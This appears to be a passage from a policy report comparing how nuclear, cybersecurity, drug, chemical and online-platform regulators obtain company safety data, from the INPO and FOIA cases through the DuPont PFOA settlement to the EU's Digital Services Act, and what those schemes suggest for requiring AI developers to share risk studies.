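INPO has no legal power over a plant, but *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, explains why chief executives still cared about its ratings. INPO's president presented the ratings at a yearly meeting of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly rated company had to sit among peers who knew its rating. Those peers had reason to be unfriendly, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all their companies.

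Bad ratings also cost the operators money, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums for their plants.

The NRC can fine an operator or shut a plant, and INPO depends on that power. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the company that the episode had embarrassed the whole industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism worked only once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

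AI developers lack most of these pressures. They have no shared insurer and no agency that licenses their models, and they compete for the same customers, which nuclear utilities mostly did not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) studies seven American security regimes and sketches three that could apply to AI developers. The paper concludes that certification by an industry body would give companies the weakest incentive to take part, but that developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them. INPO has had that advantage, and it has also had the backing of a licensing agency.

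### The Critical Mass case

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on faults at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC the reports on condition that it not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused, and the group sued under FOIA.

FOIA exempts "confidential" commercial information but does not define the word. Under a 1974 decision, National Parks v. Morton, information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would probably cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position.

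*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* went back and forth between courts for years. In 1991, the full D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many disputes with federal agencies, set aside a ruling by a panel of its own judges and took over the case.

The full court ruled for the NRC in August 1992, by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires. For information that a company volunteers, it held that an agency may withhold anything of a kind the company would not customarily release to the public. The judges reasoned that companies could stop volunteering information if agencies disclosed it, but would still have to supply required information.

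The NRC could have ordered INPO's members to hand over the reports. Critical Mass therefore warned that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented, objecting that judges would no longer check whether a submitter's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

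### What Argus Leader changed

In 2019 the Supreme Court removed most of the legal difference between voluntary and compelled information. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held 6–3 that a submitter need not show substantial competitive harm to keep its information confidential.

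Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information is confidential without such an assurance. The three dissenters would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

| Period | If a developer volunteers a study | If an agency orders it |
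|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1992 | The agency must show that release would hurt its supply of information or the developer's competitive position | The same |
| 1992 to 2019 (D.C. Circuit) | The agency must show that the developer does not customarily publish such studies | The 1974 test still applies |
| Since 2019 | The developer must keep the study private, and a promise of confidentiality makes the case secure | The same |

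The ruling matters most for studies that a government demands and a company finds embarrassing. Under the 1974 test, an agency might have had to release the results of an uplift study, because competitors could do little with them. A company can now protect those results if it has kept them confidential and the government has promised to do the same.

A requester's one remaining argument is that disclosure would not cause the kind of harm the law requires. Since 2016, FOIA has let an agency withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In Seife v. FDA (2022), a case about a drug company's trial documents, the federal appeals court in New York held that the protected interests are the submitter's commercial or financial interests. A newspaper could argue that embarrassment alone does not qualify, and the developer would answer that it loses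 customers when it is embarrassed.

### A developer sends in its study

If a developer volunteers an unpublished uplift study to CAISSI and a newspaper requests it, the developer has to show that it keeps such studies private. That could be hard if its system cards summarise similar studies, but it can reply that it has never published the full results or the transcripts. If it asked for a written promise of confidentiality before sending anything, it would probably win. Since Argus Leader, it would probably also win if a regulator had ordered it to hand over the study.

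That victory would protect the developer only from FOIA requests. Congress can still ask CAISI for the study, and another agency might use it to justify a penalty. Someone harmed by the model can demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. State agencies follow their own public-records laws, although California exempts the incident reports its AI law requires.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with more of these dangers. It protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is a detail that helps identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a malicious website or a flaw in a program. A "defensive measure" is a way to stop an attack, such as a rule that blocks the address. Companies may voluntarily share both with one another and with federal, state and local governments, but they must first remove personal information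 unrelated to the threat.

The table summarises the main protections. Most are in the part of the U.S. Code that governs what the government may do with the information.

| What a company fears | What the law provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must dismiss the suit if the company followed the law's procedures | The company can still face a suit over the breach itself |
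| A competition case | Rivals may exchange threat information and help one another respond | Price fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal |
| A public-records request | Federal, state and local agencies must refuse it | Only indicators and defensive measures qualify |
| Enforcement by a regulator | No government may use the information to regulate lawful activity | Regulators with powers over cybersecurity may use it to inform their rules |
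| Loss of legal privilege or trade secrets | Giving information to the federal government waives neither | Privilege and secrecy must have existed already |

The cybersecurity statute's public-records rule is stronger than the protection INPO won in court. The statute deems the information "voluntarily shared", the category favoured in Critical Mass, and orders agencies to withhold it "without discretion". A company does not have to prove to a judge that it customarily keeps such information private, or rely on an official's promise to withhold it.

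Officials may still use the information to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. They may not use it for any purpose the statute doesn't list.

The law also specifies who receives the data. The Department of Homeland Security runs a portal that automatically passes indicators to other federal agencies. The president may set up a second portal, but not at the Defense Department. For AI, the White House instead put a defence official in charge of designing the incident-reporting process.

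### Who took part

The government's main channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, which started in 2016. A member connects a server to its security equipment, and the machines exchange indicators without anyone writing a report. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that most indicators come from government agencies, although companies can contribute too.

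*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, gives the number of members and indicators in the programme. In the title, CISA means the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the programme, rather than the law with the same initials.

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
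|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Membership fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, which the inspector general blamed on inadequate efforts to recruit members. The law was in force the whole time, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain the decline. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, which gives companies another reason not to participate.

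The recovery in 2024 came largely from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been roughly 2 million. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the agency partly blamed the earlier collapse on one federal partner that had stopped sharing. According to DHS OIG, that partner had contributed about 9 million indicators.

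The programme costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each of its 105 members. The private members who spoke to the auditors found it useful. But only 10 of the 135 members who were asked for their views replied, and satisfied members may have been more willing to reply.

These audit figures cover only the government's own channel, not the warnings companies send one another directly or through industry groups, which the law also protects. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the law has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defences by giving companies the legal confidence to share. That may be true of private exchanges, but the figures for the government's channel offer little support for it.

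### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set the law to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains that companies could still share information after that, but the law's protections did not apply to new exchanges. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports that Congress revived the law on 12 November in the bill that ended the government shutdown.

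The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal extended the law to the end of September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but a lawyer advising one in October 2025 could not have counted on a retroactive renewal.

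A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the law again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The obstacle to a longer renewal is a dispute over online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants the renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Members of both parties support a ten-year extension. Its prospects should improve because Maggie Hassan, the Democrat expected to lead the committee from January, co-sponsored one.

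The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. In November, 35 industry groups warned that sharing could suffer without a long extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

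Both could be right. Companies that already share have agreements, staff and software in place, and most probably expected Congress to renew the law. A company that has never shared would have to persuade its lawyers first. Most AI developers have never shared this kind of data with governments, so an AI law that Congress had to renew every few months would be a poor way to get them started.

Daniel also said the government was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff. Legal protection makes sharing safer, but companies also want something useful in return.

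### How much of AI the law covers

The 2015 law already covers some AI safety data. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have shared under it the software flaws its agents exploited and the addresses they attacked from. The law would not have covered its staff's emails about the warnings in May, except perhaps for technical details in them. It does not cover the biology trial, because a beginner who grows a virus does not threaten a computer network.

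Daniel thinks that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI but would add "distillation attacks". The law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, so it might not cover a rival who opens thousands of accounts and trains a model on the answers.

Several experts cited in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for people who use AI to defend networks. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Congress could widen the law's definitions, but copying the whole law would be unwise because AI risk studies differ from cyber threat indicators.

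A cybersecurity indicator usually describes an attacker, such as the address of a malicious website. A bank that reports one reveals little about its own conduct, so a regulator loses little by promising not to use the report against the bank. An AI risk study, by contrast, describes the developer's own product. A regulator wants the study to help decide whether to require a safeguard or delay a release, and a ban on regulatory use could forbid that.

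### For and against secrecy

The argument for keeping reports from the public is that confidentiality encourages candour. INPO needs plant workers to describe their colleagues' mistakes, and they may say less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper. Companies may also carefully edit what they send to a regulator that publishes everything. Many AI studies contain methods that would help an attacker, so some secrecy would be necessary even if companies did not fear embarrassment.

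But secrecy makes it hard for the public to check the regulator. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss before Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Years of inspections by INPO and the NRC had missed it. Outsiders could not read INPO's reports, so they had no way to tell beforehand whether INPO had raised concerns that the NRC was ignoring.

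Similarly, the public learned of the FAA's estimate of future 737 MAX crashes only when a congressional committee released it a year later. A law that keeps safety studies from the public should therefore still let Congress see them and publish the important parts.

A developer could also volunteer an alarming result to the government through a protected channel so that no regulator could act on it. The 2015 law limits this tactic because it does not block legally compelled cooperation with a federal investigation. Investigators can still demand the original records from the company, but they would have to know what to ask for, and the company could accuse them of having learned it from the protected report.

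A better law for AI could exempt volunteered studies from public-records requests while letting a regulator use them to require repairs. It could also protect companies from penalties for near misses they report promptly. Companies would get less protection than under the 2015 law, so some would share less. The regulator could make up part of the loss if it had the power to demand studies, since under Argus Leader it can promise confidentiality for those too.

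In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring certain companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service treats this mandate as a complement to the voluntary scheme, which continuously circulates warnings and is meant to prevent attacks. According to Bureaucracy Times, the agency responsible for the detailed rule missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule has been under review at the White House since October 2026.

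Outside audits are another remedy for secrecy. The 2015 law required inspectors general to review the sharing every two years. They could examine the protected information and publish their conclusions without revealing it. The public knows from these reviews that one company supplied most of the indicators in 2024. An auditor of confidential AI studies could likewise publish how many studies the government received, how many found a serious danger, and how often officials acted.

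## How medicines and chemicals law obtains company studies

Legal protection for nuclear and cybersecurity reports helps only if a company is willing to share them. American medicines law instead requires a company that wants to sell a new drug to pay for trials and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results for each patient. Chemicals law is weaker. Once a chemical is on the market, its maker mostly just has to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it learns of a serious danger. DuPont learned of such a danger in 1981, but the EPA heard about it 20 years later from a lawyer who was suing the company.

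### How a drug gets approved

Congress gave the FDA its powers after two disasters. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and a 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also made companies prove that a drug works, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies.

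A company with a promising compound first sends the FDA its animal results and a plan for testing the drug in people. The FDA has 30 days to object. If small trials go well, the company usually meets FDA staff to discuss the large trials that approval will depend on, including which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, which outcome to judge it by and how many patients are needed. The company can ask for a written agreement on the design. It then knows what result the FDA will accept and commits to a main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did in the biology trial.

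The company pays for these studies. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) puts the median cost of a trial that supported a drug's approval at $19 million, ten times the cost of Active Site's biology trial.

The application for approval includes patient-level data, meaning a record of each person's treatment, test results and side effects. FDA statisticians can rerun the company's main analysis and then try others. For example, if the company left out patients who quit the trial early, the statisticians can count them as failures and see whether the drug still looks effective. FDA inspectors also visit hospitals to compare the submitted data with the original medical records. Few regulators do as much. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses, and it didn't start a pilot to examine patient-level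 data itself until 2022.

The FDA gets these data because the company needs its approval. If records are missing, the FDA can refuse the application without proving that the company hid anything. A drug reviewer can wait until the evidence is good enough.

### Trials that nobody published

For a long time, doctors saw much less of the evidence from drug trials than the FDA did. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were published with their disappointing results. A doctor who read every published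 article would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51 per cent by the FDA's judgement.

Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because companies had to describe each one to the FDA before running it. A 2007 law gives the public a similar list by requiring the sponsors of most drug trials to register them on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must generally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, so anyone can see whose results are missing.

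Knowing that a result is missing does not guarantee getting it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of 4,209 trials, and on time for only 41 per cent. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any.

### Antidepressants in children

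In the early 2000s American doctors were prescribing many antidepressants to children, although the FDA had approved only Prozac for childhood depression. The drugs' makers had run trials in children largely because Congress offered six extra months of protection from generic competition for doing so. A company earned the extension whatever its trials found, and it did not have to publish the results.

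While reviewing GlaxoSmithKline's trials of Paxil in children, FDA staff noticed that the company had filed suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under "emotional lability", a term for rapid mood swings. They asked for a separate analysis of these events, which arrived in May 2003 and showed more of them among children taking the drug. The FDA then asked the makers of other antidepressants for their data.

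Each company had classified possibly suicidal events in its own way, so the FDA could not add up their summaries. It obtained a written account of each event and sent the accounts to specialists at Columbia University, who classified the events without knowing whether the child had taken the drug or a placebo. FDA staff then combined the new classifications with the patient-level data.

The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* reports a pooled analysis of 24 trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 patients. Nearly all were company trials, and none lasted more than four months. In the analysis, 4 per cent of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 per cent on placebo, which is one extra case for every 50 children treated. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

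Individual trials had missed the risk because they were too small. The table shows what the same 4 and 2 per cent would look like in one trial of average size and in all 24 together. It uses rounded numbers, assumes that half the patients took a placebo, and treats the 24 trials as a single large trial.

| | Patients in each group | Cases on drug | Cases on placebo | How often chance alone would produce a gap this wide |
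|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average trial | 92 | 4 | 2 | 68% of the time |
| All 24 trials | 2,200 | 88 | 44 | Less than 0.1% of the time |

The FDA's calculation was more careful because it compared drug with placebo within each trial before combining the results. Three of its staff, Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), reported in *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* that the drugs multiplied the risk by 1.95 (95 per cent interval 1.28 to 2.98). Only one of the 24 trials had shown a statistically significant increase by itself, and the government had paid for it. Each company could therefore have said truthfully that none of its trials had found a statistically significant increase in risk.

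In September 2004 the FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on antidepressants, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label. The FDA ordered it the next month. The warning had to state that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents, and that doctors and families should watch patients closely after treatment starts. The order covered 32 products, including many that nobody had tested in children, because the advisers thought the data could not rule out the risk for any single drug.

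Published articles had been no more reliable than the companies' summaries. A 2001 article on Study 329, a trial of Paxil in adolescents, described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the patient-level data in *Restoring Study 329* and found that Paxil had worked no better than placebo and had caused more harm, including suicidal behaviour.

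The argument continued even with patient-level data. One later reanalysis found no increase in suicidal thinking among young people, but *Duty to Warn* (2020) objects that it used only trials of fluoxetine, the drug in Prozac, and measured suicidal thinking with a single item from a depression questionnaire. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* (2022) cites one review of trials that found a 58 per cent higher risk and several others that found no significant increase for most drugs. Critics of the warning also worry that it scared families away from treatment. The trials can't show whether it did, because they lasted only a few months and recorded no deaths. Before 2003, few people outside the companies knew there was evidence to analyse. The dispute is now mostly about how to analyse it.

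### Sending the question to the data

Trials are too small and short to catch rare side effects, so the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. Its older method is MedWatch, which collects reports from doctors, patients and companies. Wei and Heim suggest it as a possible model for AI because it is a single system with different forms for different kinds of reporter. MedWatch reports, like pilots' reports to NASA, do not show how often a problem occurs. If 500 people report a bleed, the FDA still needs to know how many took the drug and how many would have bled without it.

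Insurers have the records needed to answer this, but they don't want to hand over the medical histories of millions of customers. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could draw on data about 100 million patients by 2012. The FDA built Sentinel, which leaves the records where they are. Each participating insurer or health system converts its own records into a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay looks the same in every database. The FDA can then send the same query to every participant.

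It did this for dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. All blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, and in 2011 the FDA received a large number of reports of bleeding in patients taking dabigatran. The drug might have caused more bleeding than warfarin, the old standard treatment, or doctors might have been quicker to report problems with a new drug than with one they had used for 50 years.

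To investigate the worry, FDA staff first chose which patients and events to count. The patients had to have the heart condition and to have started either drug after using neither in the previous six months. For each drug, staff wanted the number of days patients spent on it and the number of hospital visits for bleeding in the gut or inside the skull. Sentinel's coordinating centre, based at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, wrote a program to count these. The insurers ran it on their own computers, checked the output and sent back tables of totals, which the centre added up.

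*Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) compared about 10,600 new users of dabigatran with 43,500 of warfarin. For every 100,000 days of treatment, dabigatran users had 1.6 gut bleeds and 0.8 bleeds inside the skull, compared with 3.5 and 2.4 for warfarin users. The many reports of bleeding with dabigatran were apparently due to the drug's novelty, and the FDA did not change its advice to doctors.

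The query was half right. It did not adjust for differences between the two groups, and people who got the new drug may have been younger or healthier. In 2014 the FDA finished a more careful study of over 134,000 patients in Medicare, the government's insurance programme for older people. Dabigatran again caused fewer bleeds inside the skull than warfarin, but this time about 28 per cent more major gut bleeds. A distributed query is quick and protects privacy, but checking a surprising answer may require individual records, which the government already had in this case.

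### The duty to report a danger

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs industrial chemicals. Section 8(e) requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the EPA "immediately" if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The agency takes "immediately" to mean within 30 days. The company must report even if the EPA hasn't asked for the information, unless it knows that the EPA has already been informed.

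The law did not require companies to look for dangers. In 2005 GAO found that companies generally did not test new chemicals before submitting them to the EPA, so the EPA had to estimate their toxicity from similar molecules. Congress strengthened the EPA's testing powers in 2016, but companies that must report the dangers they know about still have some reason not to look for them.

The duty has produced useful warnings. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), former EPA officials writing in *Toxic Substances*, count more than 20,000 notices since 1977. Some notices in the late 1990s concerned new studies showing that PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents, harmed animals, did not break down and was present in people all over the world. Its American manufacturer, 3M, stopped making it after talks with the EPA, which then restricted some 270 related chemicals. However, 3M had filed some paperwork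 late, and in 2006 it paid about $1.5 million over reporting failures that it had found in an audit of its own files.

In 2026 the EPA estimated that it would receive 552 notices a year from 35 companies, at a cost to them of about $5,000 each. That is cheap, but 35 companies is few for an industry of this size. This may be because dangerous discoveries are rare or because many companies don't report them, and the EPA cannot tell which from the notices.

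The EPA has also struggled to keep up with reading the chemical risk notifications it receives. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tackles Early Warning Alert System for Hazardous Chemicals* (2025). That is more than five years' worth at the current rate of submission. AIHA's *EPA Addresses Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications* (2025) reports that staff passed over 900 of them to other parts of the agency, so nearly a third were relevant to staff there who had not seen them.

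### Safety studies that cannot stay secret

Section 14 of the same law protects confidential business information but makes an exception for health and safety studies. Once a chemical is on the market, the EPA may not refuse a public-records request for such a study on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The company can still keep manufacturing processes and the proportions of a mixture secret.

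For other information, the U.S. Code requires a company to claim secrecy when it submits the document. The company must state that it has a reasonable basis to think disclosure would cause "substantial harm" to its competitive position, and one of its officials must certify that this is true. The Supreme Court dropped a similar test from FOIA in the Argus Leader case, but Congress can still keep a stricter rule for a particular industry, as it does here. Many claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The EPA must also release protected information if that is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, and a doctor treating an exposed patient can get it under a confidentiality agreement.

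The exception works only if officials apply it. The Environmental Defense Fund complained in *The Trump EPA's latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal* that the EPA had evaluated one chemical using studies it would not release. The agency gave the public only company-written summaries of most of the studies, and nothing for four of them. The Fund is an advocacy group with a strong view of the matter, but its reading of section 14 closely follows the statute's wording.

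### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA stays in human blood for years. The dates below come mainly from *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), in which the EPA's head of enforcement set out the case against the company.

| Date | What happened |
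|---|---|
| June 1981 | DuPont had data showing that PFOA had passed from pregnant workers to their babies |
| 1987 to 1991 | DuPont learned, and repeatedly confirmed, that tap water near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline for PFOA |
| May and June 1997 | The EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's answer left out the 1981 data |
| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sent the EPA copies of the company's documents |
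| July 2004 | The EPA filed its first complaint |
| December 2005 | DuPont agreed to settle |

The EPA eventually alleged eight violations. It learned the facts behind the first four from Bilott and the facts behind the other four from DuPont, after the case had begun. DuPont sent 41 boxes of documents, which included three unreported rat studies from 1997. The company said the names of the chemicals in those studies were confidential.

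DuPont argued that the 1981 data only confirmed what it had already reported from animals. The EPA replied that it had never had human evidence of this kind. That evidence could also have affected decisions about drinking water. DuPont's own guideline was 1 part per billion. According to the EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, a team formed under a state order set the level for replacing people's drinking water at 150 parts per billion in 2002. The EPA lowered that level to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006, and says information from the settlement helped justify its orders.

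The law allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, later $27,500. The 1981 data had been missing for 7,204 days, so the maximum penalty for that violation alone was $183.8 million. DuPont paid $10.25 million for all eight violations, promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects, and admitted no liability, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The $10.25 million was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, and it was less than two days of DuPont's profits that year.

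Nakayama explains the discount by saying that the EPA might have lost in court. A judge could have counted only the last five years, which would have cut the maximum for the 1981 data to $16.6 million. If the judge had also doubted that the silence directly disrupted the EPA's work, the figure would have fallen further. The agency had also weakened its own case over the water. In 1991 it had invited companies to search their files for unreported studies in return for limited penalties, because companies had said that the threat of very large fines discouraged them from looking, as the EPA (1991) acknowledged. Companies handed over more than 10,000 studies. But five years of letters and amendments left it unclear what DuPont still had to report, and the judge said she could not make sense of them. A regulator that offers an amnesty needs to state in writing exactly which violations it covers.

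The case had some deterrent effect. Nakayama reported that industry sent in significantly more notices after the first complaint, which also suggests that companies had been holding reports back. The private lawsuits cost DuPont far more than the EPA's case did. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to about 3,550 people who blamed PFOA for their illnesses.

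Section 8(e) left DuPont to judge whether its own data showed a substantial risk. The EPA had no list of the company's studies, so it could not tell that one was missing, and DuPont did not provide it even when the EPA asked directly in 1997. The information came out because a lawyer had a client who wanted DuPont's files searched and the legal power to search them. This is a strong argument against any safe harbour for AI companies that would stop injured people from demanding internal records.

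### What would carry over to AI

Most governments do not decide whether a developer may release an AI model, so they cannot withhold approval from a company that skips a study or submits a poor one. A rule that copied the FDA's data requirements would therefore work more like section 8(e) than like drug approval, because it would have to rely on fines, which a regulator can impose only for omissions it discovers.

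AI also has no agreed trial design. A drug trial tests one product for one condition, and the FDA has decades of experience judging what counts as improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) finds no perfect analogue for AI in other industries, and points out that many AI risks depend on how someone uses a model rather than on the model alone. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Doctors gave children antidepressants that the FDA had approved only for adults, and the adult trials provided little evidence of how the drugs would affect children. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model is like that, so a regulator would have to choose a few dangerous uses and set a standard test for each.

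The speed at which AI models change is a harder problem. The FDA could pool 24 trials of Paxil because the drug was the same in all of them. Hong and colleagues' biology trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and six trials of that size would together be about large enough. But if they ran over three years, each would test different models, and the average result would not describe any of them. Pooling would work only for trials run at about the same time on the same tasks, which would require several laboratories and somebody to coordinate them.

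The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A frontier AI developer could similarly agree on a set of tests before training starts and rerun them on every version. This would work better for routine updates than for a new model with abilities its developer didn't expect.

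Registration would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't need an approval decision. Before running each major safety test, a developer would enter it in a register, with the main outcome to be measured and a date for reporting the results. The regulator could keep the entries for dangerous tests private. Judging by ClinicalTrials.gov, many results would still arrive late or never unless the regulator fined developers who missed the date. But the regulator would at least know which results to ask for, which the EPA did not know in DuPont's case.

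An AI version of Sentinel would resemble the shared log searches that aviation's pooled flight data suggest, with developers sending only counts. Agreeing on a common format would be harder than in medicine, because developers have no commercial reason to agree on definitions, whereas hospitals already gave every bleed a standard code so that insurers would pay for treating it. Developers would also have a reason to undercount their own models' failures, while the insurers who answered the dabigatran query did not make the drug and so had little reason to undercount the bleeding. A regulator could instead send some of its queries to large customers, such as banks and hospitals that keep their own records of what AI agents do on their systems. These customers would see only a small part of a model's use, but they would have less to lose from an accurate count.

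Section 14 would need one change for AI, because some AI studies describe methods that would help an attacker. An AI law could stop companies from keeping a study's results secret for commercial reasons, as chemicals law does, but let the regulator, rather than the company, decide which methods to withhold.

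## How academics get data from online platforms

American laws on medicines and chemicals require companies to send studies to a government agency. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, also gives university researchers a right to internal data from the largest online platforms. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, but almost a year later no researcher had received any internal data under them. The right will extend to ChatGPT in January 2027. Academics who study other chatbots mostly depend on data that users donate and companies choose to release.

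### What Article 40 allows

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these rules. By the end of August 2026 it had listed 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. They include TikTok, Google Search and the shopping site Temu. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, and take steps to reduce them.

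Article 40 lets researchers check that work in two ways. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts in bulk. They can also apply for internal data. Ohme and Seiling give the examples of moderation records and logs of which posts people saw. To get internal data, researchers need approval as "vetted researchers", and their project must help to explain systemic risks in the EU or test the measures against them. A linguist's project on slang might qualify if it studied how slang hides drug sales, but not if it studied slang alone.

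The decision belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, notes that the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose an alternative, such as letting the researchers work on the platform's computers instead of giving them a copy. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Under the detailed rules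 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a platform's suggestions about how to give access do not bind the coordinator. A platform that still objects can seek mediation or go to court.

Under Article 40, the researcher chooses the question and an authority settles disputes about secrecy. The researcher therefore does not have to stay on good terms with the platform the way METR had to with OpenAI.

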